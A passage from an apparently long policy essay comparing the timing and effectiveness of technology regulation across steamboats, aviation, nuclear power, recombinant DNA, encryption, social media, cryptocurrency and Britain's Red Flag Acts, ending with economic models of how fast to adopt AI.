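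The win rates are weaker evidence of influence than they look. White found that Fairshake, the main committee, won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The industry helped to defeat Sherrod Brown, a critic, in Ohio's 2024 Senate race, then spent $64 million to stop him from returning to the Senate, but he won. Democratic support in the Senate didn't rise with the industry's spending either. Eighteen Democratic senators voted for the stablecoin law in 2025, but none voted to advance the Clarity Act a year later, after the industry had spent far more. Many of them objected to the Trump family's own cryptocurrency businesses.

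The industry did better with the executive branch. The SEC dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase in February 2025, a month after Trump took office, and NPR notes that the agency's chairman, Paul Atkins, is a former adviser to the industry. The stablecoin law probably fits both readings, since holders gained reserves and priority in bankruptcy, while issuers gained legal standing under what Senator John Thune, the Republican leader, called a "light-touch approach". The Clarity Act's defeat is harder to reconcile with the theory that an entrenched industry gets the law it wants, unless the industry needed the law less once the agencies were friendly. The industry's customers may need the law more, because four years after FTX failed, no federal statute requires an ordinary American exchange to keep customers' coins separate from its own.

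## What predicted early and effective oversight

American airlines accepted federal inspectors when they carried fewer than 6,000 passengers a year. Cryptocurrency exchanges have millions of American customers but still no federal duty to keep those customers' coins separate from their own. Several explanations fit this contrast, but fewer also fit the other technologies.

Nuclear power is a useful seventh case because Collingridge thought it showed his dilemma at its worst. In 1946 Congress gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all American fissionable material, hoping to preserve the country's monopoly on the atomic bomb. A 1954 law let private companies build reactors under licence from the Commission, and the country's first full-scale nuclear power station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

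| Technology and rule | First commercial use | Binding from | Lag in years | Scale at oversight | Trigger | Sanction | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US licences | 1957 | 1954 | −3 | 0 | Wartime atomic bombs | Loss of licence | No projected radiation deaths from the one large US reactor failure |
| Recombinant DNA, NIH guidelines | 1982 | 1976 | −6 | 0 | Scientists' own warning | Loss of federal grants | No epidemics, but the risk was probably small |
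| Civil aviation, US | 1914 | 1926 | 12 | 0.0006% | Industry requests, airmail contracts | Fines, loss of licence | Death rate fell steeply; the rules' share is unknown |
| Cryptocurrency, US money-laundering rules | 2010 | 2013 | 3 | 0.01% | No disaster | Fines, seizure | Did not protect customers' coins |
| Steamboats, 1838 Act | 1807 | 1838 | 31 | 20% | *Moselle* explosion | $500 fine | None measurable |
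| Social media, Australia | 2004 | 2015 | 11 | 49% | Bullying of children | Fines | Unmeasured; Germany's 2018 law slightly reduced hate crimes |
| Cryptocurrency, EU | 2010 | 2024 | 14 | 77% | Facebook's planned currency | Loss of authorization | Too recent to judge |
| Steamboats, 1852 Act | 1807 | 1853 | 46 | 81% | *Henry Clay* fire | Loss of licence | Explosions about 65% below the expected rate |
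| Medicines, US safety review | Before 1800 | 1938 | Over 100 | Unknown | Elixir Sulfanilamide | Ban on sale | Thalidomide harmed 17 American children and about 5,000 West German ones |

Steamboats and cryptocurrency have two rows each because a weak or narrow rule came years before a stronger one. The medicines row starts in 1938 because the 1906 Act gave officials no power over dangerous drugs that were accurately labeled.

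The lag before oversight was almost the same for aviation and social media, but airlines had hardly any passengers when their rules arrived, while Facebook already had half its later users. Scale is therefore a better guide than lag to whether oversight was early, but it is a poor guide to whether oversight worked. The money-laundering rules reached cryptocurrency very early but did not protect FTX's customers. The second steamboat law came when traffic was near its peak, and explosions then fell sharply.

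Nuclear power's safety record is better than its reputation. Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected death toll is zero. The projected toll from radiation at Fukushima in 2011 is also zero, although the evacuation killed about 50 ill and elderly people. Chernobyl killed about 35 people quickly and will probably kill about 4,000 more through cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010. But Parson warns that a few decades may be too short to judge a technology whose worst accidents are rare, and he thinks the risks from nuclear waste and stolen material remain unresolved.

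### Developers who need public confidence

Aircraft makers asked for inspectors because they feared that accidents would scare passengers away. In *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, Wansley (2016) explains why a careful company might want rules for everyone. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, so one vivid accident at the least cautious firm can turn the public against the whole industry. He suggests that an early crash could have led to tight restrictions on passenger flying even though its benefits outweighed its risks. Barnstormers were already hurting the public's opinion of flying, and airlines wanted them licensed.

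Cryptocurrency exchanges also depend on trust, since customers leave their money with them. Yet several exchanges left New York rather than apply for its licence. Steamboat owners fought to keep ferries and tugs out of the 1852 law, even though steamboats had been exploding for decades. An industry's support for regulation seems to depend on whether customers stay away until somebody reassures them. Many would-be airline passengers took the train instead. River towns had no good substitute for the steamboat, and hundreds of millions of people bought cryptocurrency without waiting for a regulator.

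### A small expert community

About 150 people, many of them dependent on the same funder, settled the terms of recombinant DNA research in four days. Parson thinks that small, close-knit groups of researchers can argue about a danger with more focus and less inflammatory rhetoric than the public can. His second example is from physics, where some scientists feared that new particle colliders on Long Island and near Geneva might set off a process that destroyed the Earth. Specialists assessed the risk, most were satisfied, and the experiments went ahead.

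Human embryo editing also began with a fairly small group of biologists, but it went differently. After a precise gene-editing tool called CRISPR-Cas9 became available around 2013, scientists quickly called for a pause on changing embryos in ways that children would inherit. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had made the first gene-edited babies, and other researchers had known and had not stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, but scientists disagreed over a renewed call for a worldwide moratorium.

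Michael Vermeer, of the research organization RAND, thinks the 1975 agreement held because its scope was narrow and technical. The embryo debate involved more people, more money and ethical disagreements that experiments could not settle. He applies the same reasoning to a 2023 call for a pause in AI development, which even many of its signatories ignored. He thinks a pause is unlikely to succeed until people agree about the risk it is meant to address. On this evidence, a small community helps, but mainly when its members already share a view of the danger and a funder can punish anyone who violates an agreement.

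### A point of control

A regulator needs something it can withhold, as NIH could withhold grants and the Atomic Energy Commission could withhold reactor fuel. Reactors are also few and large, with trained operators, and airliners come in a few standard designs. Parson argues that these features made up for poor knowledge of the risks. Nobody could calculate the chance of a meltdown accurately, but engineers could add several layers of protection, and hardly anyone in politics opposed strict control in principle.

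Encryption, the scrambling of data so that only someone with the right key can read it, had no such bottleneck. In the 1970s academics invented a method that made strong encryption practical for ordinary businesses. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared losing access to them. It tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding the research. It then told an engineering institute that a conference on the subject would break arms-export rules. The warning led to bad publicity and hearings in Congress.

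The NSA had more success in 1979, when it agreed with academics on limits to security reviews, but officials let that cooperation lapse. For the next two decades the government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, while banks and online shops came to depend on it. By about 2000 the government had mostly abandoned the controls. Vermeer concludes that they probably slowed the spread of encryption without stopping the people who most worried the NSA. The controls also reduced American software firms' sales.

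There is strong evidence that oversight comes late or works poorly without a control point, but weaker evidence that having one leads to early and effective oversight, because a government must also want to use it and know how. Social media had a very good control point, since a handful of companies with offices and bank accounts ran the main services, but governments still waited more than a decade to act. The Soviet state owned all its reactors and their fuel, yet Parson describes Chernobyl as a combination of dangerous design, untrained staff, reckless operation and a botched emergency response.

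### Sudden harm and the theory of triggering disasters

Political scientists have studied disasters that trigger new laws as "focusing events", a term John Kingdon coined in 1984. In his account, problems compete for attention, experts work on solutions, and the political mood shifts, each separately from the others. A law becomes possible when someone brings the three together during a short "window of opportunity", which a disaster can open.

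Thomas Birkland made the idea testable. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), he defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of it, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The *Moselle* explosion and the Christchurch broadcast meet every part of this definition, while the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health meet hardly any. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even Covid-19 does not qualify, because experts had expected a pandemic and it unfolded slowly everywhere. Politicians usually learn of slow harms through accumulating statistics.

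Many disasters change nothing. Birkland's (1998) study of natural disasters and industrial accidents, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate discussion in their field. Interest groups then try to widen the issue or contain it. But this attention does not necessarily lead to a law. School shootings, for example, dominate American politics for a time but rarely lead to legislation, partly because rival campaigners fill the debate with competing accounts of the problem.

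*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), the largest test of whether disasters lead to better policy, compared 85 countries over eight years. Countries with more frequent or more severe natural disasters were generally no more likely to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk, even after allowing for income, the type of hazard and the initial quality of their policies. The result may not carry over fully to technology, because floods and earthquakes have no manufacturer to regulate and eight years is short compared with the history of steamboats.

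The usual accounts are biased because they start from a law and look back for the disaster that preceded it. Two of the three federal steamboat laws followed a disaster by less than three months, which makes disasters look like a strong cause of legislation. The link looks weaker when the disasters are the starting point. Congress passed no safety law after the *Aetna* or the *Helen McGregor*, and it took almost six years to act after the *Sultana*, the deadliest by far. The *Sultana* disaster happened in the last week of April 1865, when newspapers were still full of Lincoln's assassination.

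DeLeo and colleagues review research suggesting that a single event seldom creates an opportunity for policy change and that experience has to accumulate. This fits aviation, where Congress passed its 1958 reform after the second of two mid-air collisions. A disaster can also break a deadlock over existing proposals. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress ended a long stalemate and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

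A disaster's effect on policy also depends on how people explain it to the public. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* describes how campaigners use stories to turn an event into an argument for a particular policy, as the Secretary of Agriculture did in 1937 with photographs of a girl killed by the elixir. This makes the theory harder to test, since an observer can always blame poor storytelling when a disaster doesn't lead to a law. The events also vary widely. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* lists a novel, a consumer report, the Bhopal gas leak and the slow spread of thalidomide injuries among the "tragedies" that scholars have credited with producing laws. That category is so broad that it would be hard to find a law that no tragedy preceded.

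How soon and how well regulators act also depends partly on whether people can trace a harm to its cause. Parson, who reviewed environmental problems, expects more difficulty and delay when the cause of harm is newly discovered than when the technology is new. Regulators struggled with smog from car exhaust in the 1950s and damage to the ozone layer in the 1970s partly because scientists had only just worked out how each came about. Regulation can still be slow when the cause is known. Congress waited sixteen years after the Franklin Institute's report on boilers to require a proper test.

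Sudden, traceable harm is not necessary either. The earliest rules in the table, for nuclear power and recombinant DNA, came before either had caused a civilian disaster. The atomic bomb had already demonstrated the destructive power of nuclear reactions, and biologists feared an epidemic, though none occurred.

### An agency and a bill already in place

An existing agency can apply old law to a new product almost at once, as the US Treasury did with cryptocurrency exchanges in 2013 and the FDA did with recombinant insulin. An agency can also prepare for a chance to get stronger laws. FDA's *Part II*, a history of the 1938 Act, explains that once Franklin Roosevelt was president, the agency had somebody willing to listen to its requests for legal standards of quality, control of advertising, a ban on false medical claims, and a clear right to inspect factories.

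But agencies also defend their own authority. The Federal Trade Commission's lobbying to keep its power over drug advertising helped defeat the bill in 1936. In cryptocurrency, the SEC and the CFTC each had partial authority over exchanges, and neither checked that the exchanges held their customers' coins. Existing powers can lead to early oversight of the harms they were written for without covering newer ones.

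Congress can act faster after a disaster if a bill has already been drafted. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* describes how interest groups fought over the text of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act for years before the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, by which time most of it was ready. The 1852 steamboat law drew on a committee report from 1840. Without a disaster, drafted bills tend not to pass. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and Congress passed none of them.

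A disaster does not guarantee that a law will pass. The Clarity Act stalled in the Senate almost four years after FTX collapsed. Safety review before sale, the most important part of the 1938 Act, was missing from every earlier draft. Preparation seems to affect how quickly a law passes more than what it contains.

### Waiting for information while an industry grows

Scholars of new technology cite entrenchment most often as the explanation, and Wansley gives the most detailed account of how it happens. He argues that American agencies fail to regulate new risks just when regulation would be politically easy.

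Before an agency can regulate a new technology, it has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer the important ones. It usually also has to show that the rule's benefits justify its costs. Companies can then challenge the rule in court, where a judge can strike it down as arbitrary. Each step requires facts, and little is known about a new technology. An agency that can offer only guesses will probably lose in court, so it waits. Firms can prolong the delay by submitting comments that raise doubts nobody can yet resolve.

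While an agency gathers evidence, the industry organizes. At first the industry may consist of start-ups with no lobbyists or trade association. Later it has both, along with employees and customers who would suffer under strict rules. The few firms that bear the cost of a safety rule care about it intensely, but its benefit is spread thinly over the public. By the time the agency has its evidence, the companies can block a rule.

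Wansley adds that public habits can become entrenched without any lobbying. Only about 5 million Americans had mobile phone subscriptions in 1990. If scientists had found then that phones caused cancer (there is no good evidence that they do), Congress could have restricted them, but today voters would resist. Opinions can also harden along political lines. In an experiment he cites on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small particles, people who knew almost nothing about it did not divide by cultural outlook. Among people who read two paragraphs on its risks and benefits, 86% of those with hierarchical, individualist values thought the benefits were greater, compared with 23% of those with egalitarian, communal values.

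Wansley's remedy is to let agencies run experiments with a new technology and temporarily ban its use outside those experiments. The ban would end unless the agency wrote a rule. The pause that Paul Berg and his colleagues requested in 1974 was a voluntary version of this. Wansley excludes some dangers from the proposal, including catastrophic ones, for which randomized experiments might be impossible or unethical.

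Social media fits the second half of Wansley's argument very well, because its companies grew rich and popular while most governments watched. It fits the first half less well, since the United States had no agency with a general mandate over social media and so no official was waiting for enough evidence to act. Congress's early delays on steamboats came a century before most of these hurdles existed. Researchers also dispute whether the hurdles slow agencies much. A study of rules at the US Department of the Interior found little sign that they do, though another scholar called its methods deficient. Wansley concedes that he can't prove his claims in the abstract. He relies on fracking and e-cigarettes, with driverless cars as a more tentative third example.

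Parson reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of pollution. He writes that advocates of control usually lose the first round or two, but their chances improve with time because the harm becomes harder to dismiss as an industry grows, and engineers show that cleaner methods are affordable. The disagreement is partly about whether the damage can be tolerated until controls arrive. Parson acknowledges that his optimism assumes nature can withstand the delay.

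The older cases suggest that an entrenched industry affects what a law contains more than whether one passes. Patent medicines were already a large trade when Congress passed the 1906 Act over the makers' objections, but the Act still allowed the sale of dangerous drugs if their labels were accurate. Congress regulated steamboats in 1852, when the trade was near its peak, but granted the industry an exemption for ferries and tugs. In the United States, the strength of the social media and cryptocurrency industries may also have delayed regulation, though constitutional limits and disagreements between the parties would have caused delay anyway.

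### Technical staff and precise standards

Specific rules and capable enforcement have little to do with whether oversight comes early, but they are the best available predictor of whether it works. Steamboats offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The 1852 law replaced inspectors who sought fees with salaried specialists, and required a pressure test instead of a glance at the boiler. Unlike earlier regulation, it had a measurable effect, although better pumps were spreading at the same time and may explain some of the improvement. FTX's customers in Japan, where a regulator enforced a specific custody rule, also fared better than its customers elsewhere.

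A precise standard can still be wrong. The 1838 Act required iron steering gear that made boats harder to control. American export rules led companies to deliberately weaken the encryption in their products, and Vermeer reports that in 2023 researchers traced flaws in a radio system used by police forces to the same practice. A regulator's staff can also lose direct knowledge of the technology they oversee, as happened at the FAA when it let Boeing do much of the checking of the 737 MAX.

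### Lessons that other comparisons have drawn

Two groups of scholars have done similar work. Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott drew five lessons for nanotechnology in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight* (2009).

1. Keep the public's trust. One accident can undo years of work, as the death of the teenager Jesse Gelsinger in a gene therapy trial did. False reassurance is also damaging. British officials insisted that mad cow disease could not spread to people, and then people began to die of it.
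2. Don't single out a new technology without evidence that it is riskier than what it replaces. The EU regulates a herbicide-resistant crop strictly if breeders used genetic engineering, but not if they used radiation or chemicals, which cause more unintended mutations.
3. Make rules easy to revise, for example with expiry dates or compulsory reviews.
4. Take moral and social objections seriously. Thousands of people sent the FDA such objections to food from cloned animals, and the agency replied that it had no authority to consider them.
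5. Harmonize rules between countries early, before national differences harden.

The first two lessons can conflict, as Marchant and colleagues acknowledge, because the public may trust a technology only if it faces special rules. In 2006 dozens of Germans fell ill after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, and campaigners demanded a worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology. Interest faded once the government announced that the spray contained no nanotechnology. The second lesson, equal treatment, also conflicts with early oversight. NIH's guidelines applied to a technique simply because it was new, and otherwise they could hardly have come before the products. The United States moved towards equal treatment in 1986, after ten years of experience, when it based biotechnology rules on a product's properties.

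Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and emphasized lasting agreement on norms, the difference between controlling objects and controlling information, and cooperation between government and the private sector. His account of the NSA supports the first and third of Marchant and colleagues' lessons. The agency lost the trust of researchers and companies, and it did not change its rules as the uses of encryption changed.

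The two studies disagree about whether to include moral questions. Marchant and colleagues want agencies to hear ethical objections, perhaps through advisory committees, while Vermeer's evidence suggests that people agree more easily when they leave ethics out. Both may be right, since they are concerned with different outcomes. The biologists at Asilomar reached an agreement in four days by keeping their agenda narrow, but some of the issues they left out came back decades later in the fight over genetically modified food.

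Researchers also disagree about whether national rules must come before international ones. Marchant and colleagues quote Francis Fukuyama's view that they must, but point out that neither Europe nor the United States would give way on genetically modified food once each had its own law. Aviation supports their point, because the Paris Convention set common standards in 1919, when few countries had their own. The nuclear evidence is more ambiguous. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, just as commercial reactors were starting, and President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Only ten have ever built one, though Vermeer thinks the programme to share peaceful technology probably sped up the spread of weapons as well as creating much of the system that limits it.

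Vermeer thinks the right model for AI depends on how dangerous it is and how easy it is to build. If dangerous AI needs scarce resources and equipment that inspectors can track, he thinks nuclear controls are the closest guide. If AI poses little danger, he thinks the hands-off approach to the early internet would suit it. If it is both dangerous and easy to build, he prefers the biologists' approach and warns against repeating the mistakes made with encryption.

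### What seven famous cases cannot settle

Seven technologies are too few to test eight predictors. If each predictor is simply present or absent, there are 2⁸, or 256, possible combinations, and the cases cover at most seven of them. Predictors also occur together. Recombinant DNA had a small community, a single funder, worried developers and no established industry, so nobody can say which of these made its oversight early and effective.

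The cases are also famous, because people remember technologies that killed someone, nearly did, or became celebrated for avoiding it. A fair sample would include products that spread without rules and did no harm, as well as hazards that a standards committee dealt with before any journalist noticed. Vermeer chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. His judgement of the internet also depends on what he counts as the internet. He calls its early governance perhaps the best case of private leadership in partnership with government, but he is mostly describing technical standards. Social media, which runs on those standards, is among the cases in the table where oversight came latest.

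Hindsight affects how we judge these cases. The biologists' fears now look exaggerated and the early worries about steam boilers look obviously right, but in 1975 nobody knew whether the biologists' fears were justified. Parson suspects that luck may explain the clean record of recombinant DNA, and the same could be true of the particle colliders. If he is right, what the two cases have in common would be a poor guide to the next technology.

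Most of the dates are American, which affects some of the results. Britain licensed pilots and aircraft before its first daily airline service, so aviation's lag is slightly negative there, compared with 12 years in the United States. France regulated steam boilers in 1823, fifteen years before the United States. Wansley's legal hurdles, Section 230 and the First Amendment are all specific to the United States. A table built from French or Japanese records might give less weight to entrenched industries and more to how readily a civil service can issue binding rules without waiting for a legislature.

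## What early rules cost and when waiting pays

Most of the harm in the cases so far came from rules that arrived late or did too little. Early rules can also do harm, but that harm is harder to count, as the dispute over drug lag showed. Opponents of early regulation often cite Victorian Britain, where Parliament once required someone to walk in front of every steam engine on the road.

### The Red Flag Acts

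Steam coaches ran on British roads in the 1830s but had almost disappeared by 1860. By then, most steam vehicles on the roads were heavy farm engines moving between jobs. Their makers wanted a clear right to use the roads, and an Act of 1861 granted it while also setting tolls and speed limits.

Parliament sharply tightened the rules for road engines in 1865, after members heard about fatal accidents and about engines nine feet wide in twelve-foot lanes. One member, Mr Ayrton, objected that slow engines would block traffic more than fast ones, and thought ten miles an hour might suit London better than two. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, also blames lobbying by railways and carriage operators, though others dispute that.

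| Act | Speed limit, country and town | Person walking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 10 and 5 mph | None |
| 1865 | 4 and 2 mph | At least 60 yards ahead, with a red flag |
| 1878 | 4 and 2 mph | At least 20 yards ahead, no flag |
| 1896 (vehicles under 3 tons) | 14 mph, or less where officials chose | None |

National law therefore required the flag for only 13 years, although some counties kept it in their by-laws. The requirement for a walker and the very low speed limit lasted 31 years. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) corrects the common belief that the first London to Brighton car run, in November 1896, celebrated the end of the flag requirement.

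The Acts hurt motoring because Parliament had worded them too broadly. The 1865 Act covered any vehicle "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power", so a rule meant for engines of up to 14 tons also applied to a one-ton car. But Karl Benz did not build a successful petrol car until 1885, so whatever harm the Acts did to cars happened within about a decade.

Some people clearly ran into the law in that decade. The inventor Edward Butler gave up his petrol cycle in 1890, writing that the authorities would not allow it on the roads, according to Motorcycle Timeline's *1890-1899*. In January 1896 a constable in Kent chased William Arnold's imported Benz, which was doing about eight miles an hour with nobody walking in front. Fines and costs came to £4 6s. Malcolm Jeal, in *1895 Cars Imported into Britain*, found no imported car in use on British roads before 1895, and Grace's Guide counts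 seven imports by the end of that year. Traffic in Towns' *The growth of motor traffic* dates the first import to 1888, but also says that the Acts kept cars from becoming established for a few years. By 1914 Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles.

The evidence is poor for the larger claim that the Acts made Britain lose its lead in making cars. *Boiler Wrecks* repeats the claim but says in a footnote that proving it is outside the article's scope. Some historians of the British motor industry date its birth to the 1896 repeal, while others think the Acts mattered little and point to cheap coal, good steam engines and firms that preferred fine workmanship to volume. Butler had no capital to start production. Figures from the historian James Laux, quoted by Brass Car Era, show that in 1903 France made 14,100 cars, Britain 2,000 and Germany 1,450. Germany's low output makes the gap between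 Britain and France weaker evidence against the Acts, because Germany had invented the petrol car and critics of the Acts count it among the freer countries.

The rule probably delayed the use of cars by a few years, but it has not been shown to have caused a lasting loss to industry. Its clearest fault was that Parliament took so long to correct it, when it had been written for earlier machines and was plainly out of date.

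Early definitions can also cover too little. California's S.B. 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks* cites a projection that the price of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Starting in 2027, officials could have changed the computing threshold but not lowered the cost threshold, so the law would have stopped covering equally capable models as they got cheaper.

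### Nuclear power

American nuclear licensing came before commercial nuclear power, and almost everyone ended up unhappy with it. The 1954 law made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging and policing a private nuclear industry. In 1957 Congress capped what the industry would have to pay after an accident.

Opponents of nuclear power thought the Atomic Energy Commission put promotion ahead of safety, and they had some evidence. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission was not properly considering the environmental effects of the plants it licensed. The next year, at hearings on the emergency systems for cooling an overheating reactor, some government experts testified that they doubted the safety calculations. Congress broke up the Commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing in January 1975, and the promotional work went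 to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

Utilities then had the opposite complaint. Regulators kept adding requirements while plants were under construction, so builders had to redo finished work. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that this tightening had roughly quadrupled the cost of a plant, after adjusting for inflation.

Construction costs did rise that steeply, but much of the increase was under way before the new regulator existed. The old regulator was already tightening its rules, however. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) collected construction costs for reactors around the world, excluding interest and adjusting for inflation. Among American reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the cost rose from roughly $600–900 per kilowatt to $1,800–2,500.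 Reactors finished after the accident cost far more again. Costs rose much less in several other countries and fell in South Korea, and all of these countries also had safety rules.

Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the rise in American reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as engineering services and supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Safety rules explained only part of that increase, because productivity on site had also fallen badly.

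These findings rule out the strong form of Cohen's position, but they don't show what percentage of the cost increase came from regulation, because a supervisor's salary counts as a soft cost even if the supervisor is there to satisfy an inspector. Rising costs were only one reason utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors in the 1970s and 1980s. Demand for electricity was also growing more slowly than they had forecast, and interest rates were high. Still, if regulation explains even a quarter of the cost increase, the harm was large, because power companies burned coal instead, and coal smoke was killing thousands of Americans a year.

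### When slower adoption is better

The best-known economic analysis of when to hold back a promising technology, in the case of AI, is *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023). It models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may be capable of causing a disaster. Nobody knows at first whether it is, but each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

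If the disaster comes, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become. Most would like to switch back, but some cannot. For example, a school system that relies on chatbots may be unable to drop them even after finding that pupils learn less.

A planner who cares about everyone should let a sector switch only if the gain this year is larger than the expected loss. With the new technology equally useful in every sector, the condition is

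New − Old > μ × λ × η × [Old ÷ (ρ − g(old)) + (δ − 1) × New ÷ (ρ − g(new))]

New and Old are the sector's yearly output with each technology, and g is the yearly growth of each. μ is the believed probability that a disaster will ever happen, and λ is its chance of arriving in a given year if it is going to happen. η is the probability that a sector gets trapped, δ is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The left side is this year's gain. On the right, μ × λ × η is the chance of getting trapped this year, and the bracket is the present value of everything a trapped sector loses from then on.

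In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman initially set μ at 20%. This is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they want to include lesser disasters as well. They set λ at 5%, η at one half and ρ at 4%, and vary δ from 1 to 5 across sectors. They assume the old technology grows 2% a year and the new one 2.6%.

After 20 years without a disaster, the new technology produces 1.13 for every 1.00 from the old, a gain of 0.13. The estimated probability of a disaster has fallen to 8.4%, which puts the yearly chance of getting trapped at about 0.2%. A sector with δ = 1 would lose 50 if trapped, so its expected loss is about 0.11. That is less than the gain, so it should switch. A sector with δ = 2 should wait, because it would lose 131 if trapped and its expected loss of 0.27 exceeds the gain.

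Repeating the calculation for every sector gives the share that should be using the new technology. The last column is for a technology that grows 3.8% a year.

| Years without a disaster | Belief that one will come | Share switched, 2.6% growth | Share switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
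| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The surprising result is that a better technology should spread more slowly, because its damage grows with its power and people who expect a very rich future lose little by adopting it a few years late.

That result depends heavily on the discount rate, ρ. At 3.8% growth and a 4% discount rate, the two almost cancel, so harm in the distant future counts nearly as much as harm today. If ρ is 5% and nothing else changes, the condition implies full adoption of the faster technology after about 32 years and the slower one after about 36. The wait for the faster technology nearly halves, and it is now fully adopted first. Economists often disagree about whether to use 4% or 5%, so the 60-year figure is not very reliable.

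The case for some delay is stronger. It depends on some sectors being unable to switch back. If every sector could (η = 0), the right side would be zero and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. The case also depends on the damage exceeding the benefit, which the model assumes.

Without regulation, firms adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a use that is bad for democracy can be very good for a social media company. A tax on each sector equal to the damage its firms ignore would correct both problems, but the government would have to know the damage in each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a cruder rule that bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leaves the others unrestricted. They prove that some version of this rule is better than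 doing nothing. NIH's 1976 guidelines for recombinant DNA worked in much the same way.

### Learning by using the technology

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger as time passes, and they learn just as fast if nobody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that they made this assumption mostly for simplicity.

Joshua Gans's *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) assumes instead that people find out about harms only through real use. Delaying a technology then also delays the information, so the argument for waiting weakens or reverses. In the formula, λ could be replaced by λ times the share of sectors using the technology. With no users that product is zero, so society would learn nothing about the harms and its level of concern would be the same after 60 years of delay.

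Gans finds that the case for faster adoption is strongest when people can reverse it, because they can discover the harm early and then stop. When they can't, faster adoption still brings information sooner but leaves more sectors stuck if the technology proves harmful, so the best pace depends on how the two effects compare. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, summarizes Gans as showing when society should let an industry grow despite the risks and when it should even speed up that growth.

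Which model fits is a factual question about each technology, and the answer differs among the older cases. Researchers could answer the main questions about steam boilers, engineered bacteria and Elixir Sulfanilamide through experiments that didn't put the public at risk, so a pause could give them time to learn. No laboratory experiment could have shown what Facebook does to a school where every pupil uses it. Thalidomide falls between these cases, because Americans waited and learned from what happened to West Germans who took the drug.

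Even then, learning by use helps only if somebody is looking, and much of the best evidence about social media stayed inside the companies.

### A race with a growing industry

Both models assume that governments can act on the dangers they discover. Steven Callander, a political economist at Stanford, drops that assumption. He agrees with Gans that people learn by doing, but adds that the growth that produces this knowledge also produces an interest group.

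Gans's chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research makes its argument without equations. An industry's political strength comes from the votes it can deliver through its employees and suppliers, a message the public likes, money, and a presence in the right districts. All of these tend to grow with sales. By the time a policymaker who waits has learned the right rule, the industry may be able to block it. In Gans's terms, adoption starts out reversible, and politics makes it irreversible.

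Callander argues that early rules can also hold back the technology itself. The first companies in a market are also the first to get involved in politics, and they can lobby for standards that suit their own designs. Later entrants then have reason to copy those designs, and better approaches may never be tried.

He suggests that governments give an agency authority early, before anyone knows what the rules should say, rather than write detailed rules at once. Companies then could not shop around for a friendly regulator later. He asks how finance would look if Congress had set up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s. He would also keep the richest parts of an industry separate from the parts with the most jobs and public sympathy.

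This argument depends on industry's political power growing faster than the public's willingness to act. Wansley and Parson disagree about that, and the record is mixed. Callander warns about cryptocurrency, whose companies were the largest corporate donors in the 2024 elections, yet the Clarity Act still stalled in the Senate. His preferred remedy looks good even if he is wrong about which grows faster, because an agency that turns out to have nothing to do costs little.

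### The argument for legal restraint

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks even this goes too far. In *Law Proofing the Future* he describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church welcomed the printing press before it banned books, and the English Crown went from printing proclamations to licensing printers. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading "brain-rot". In 1954, after Senate hearings on comic books and crime, publishers adopted a censorship code to avoid a law, and the code stifled the medium for decades.

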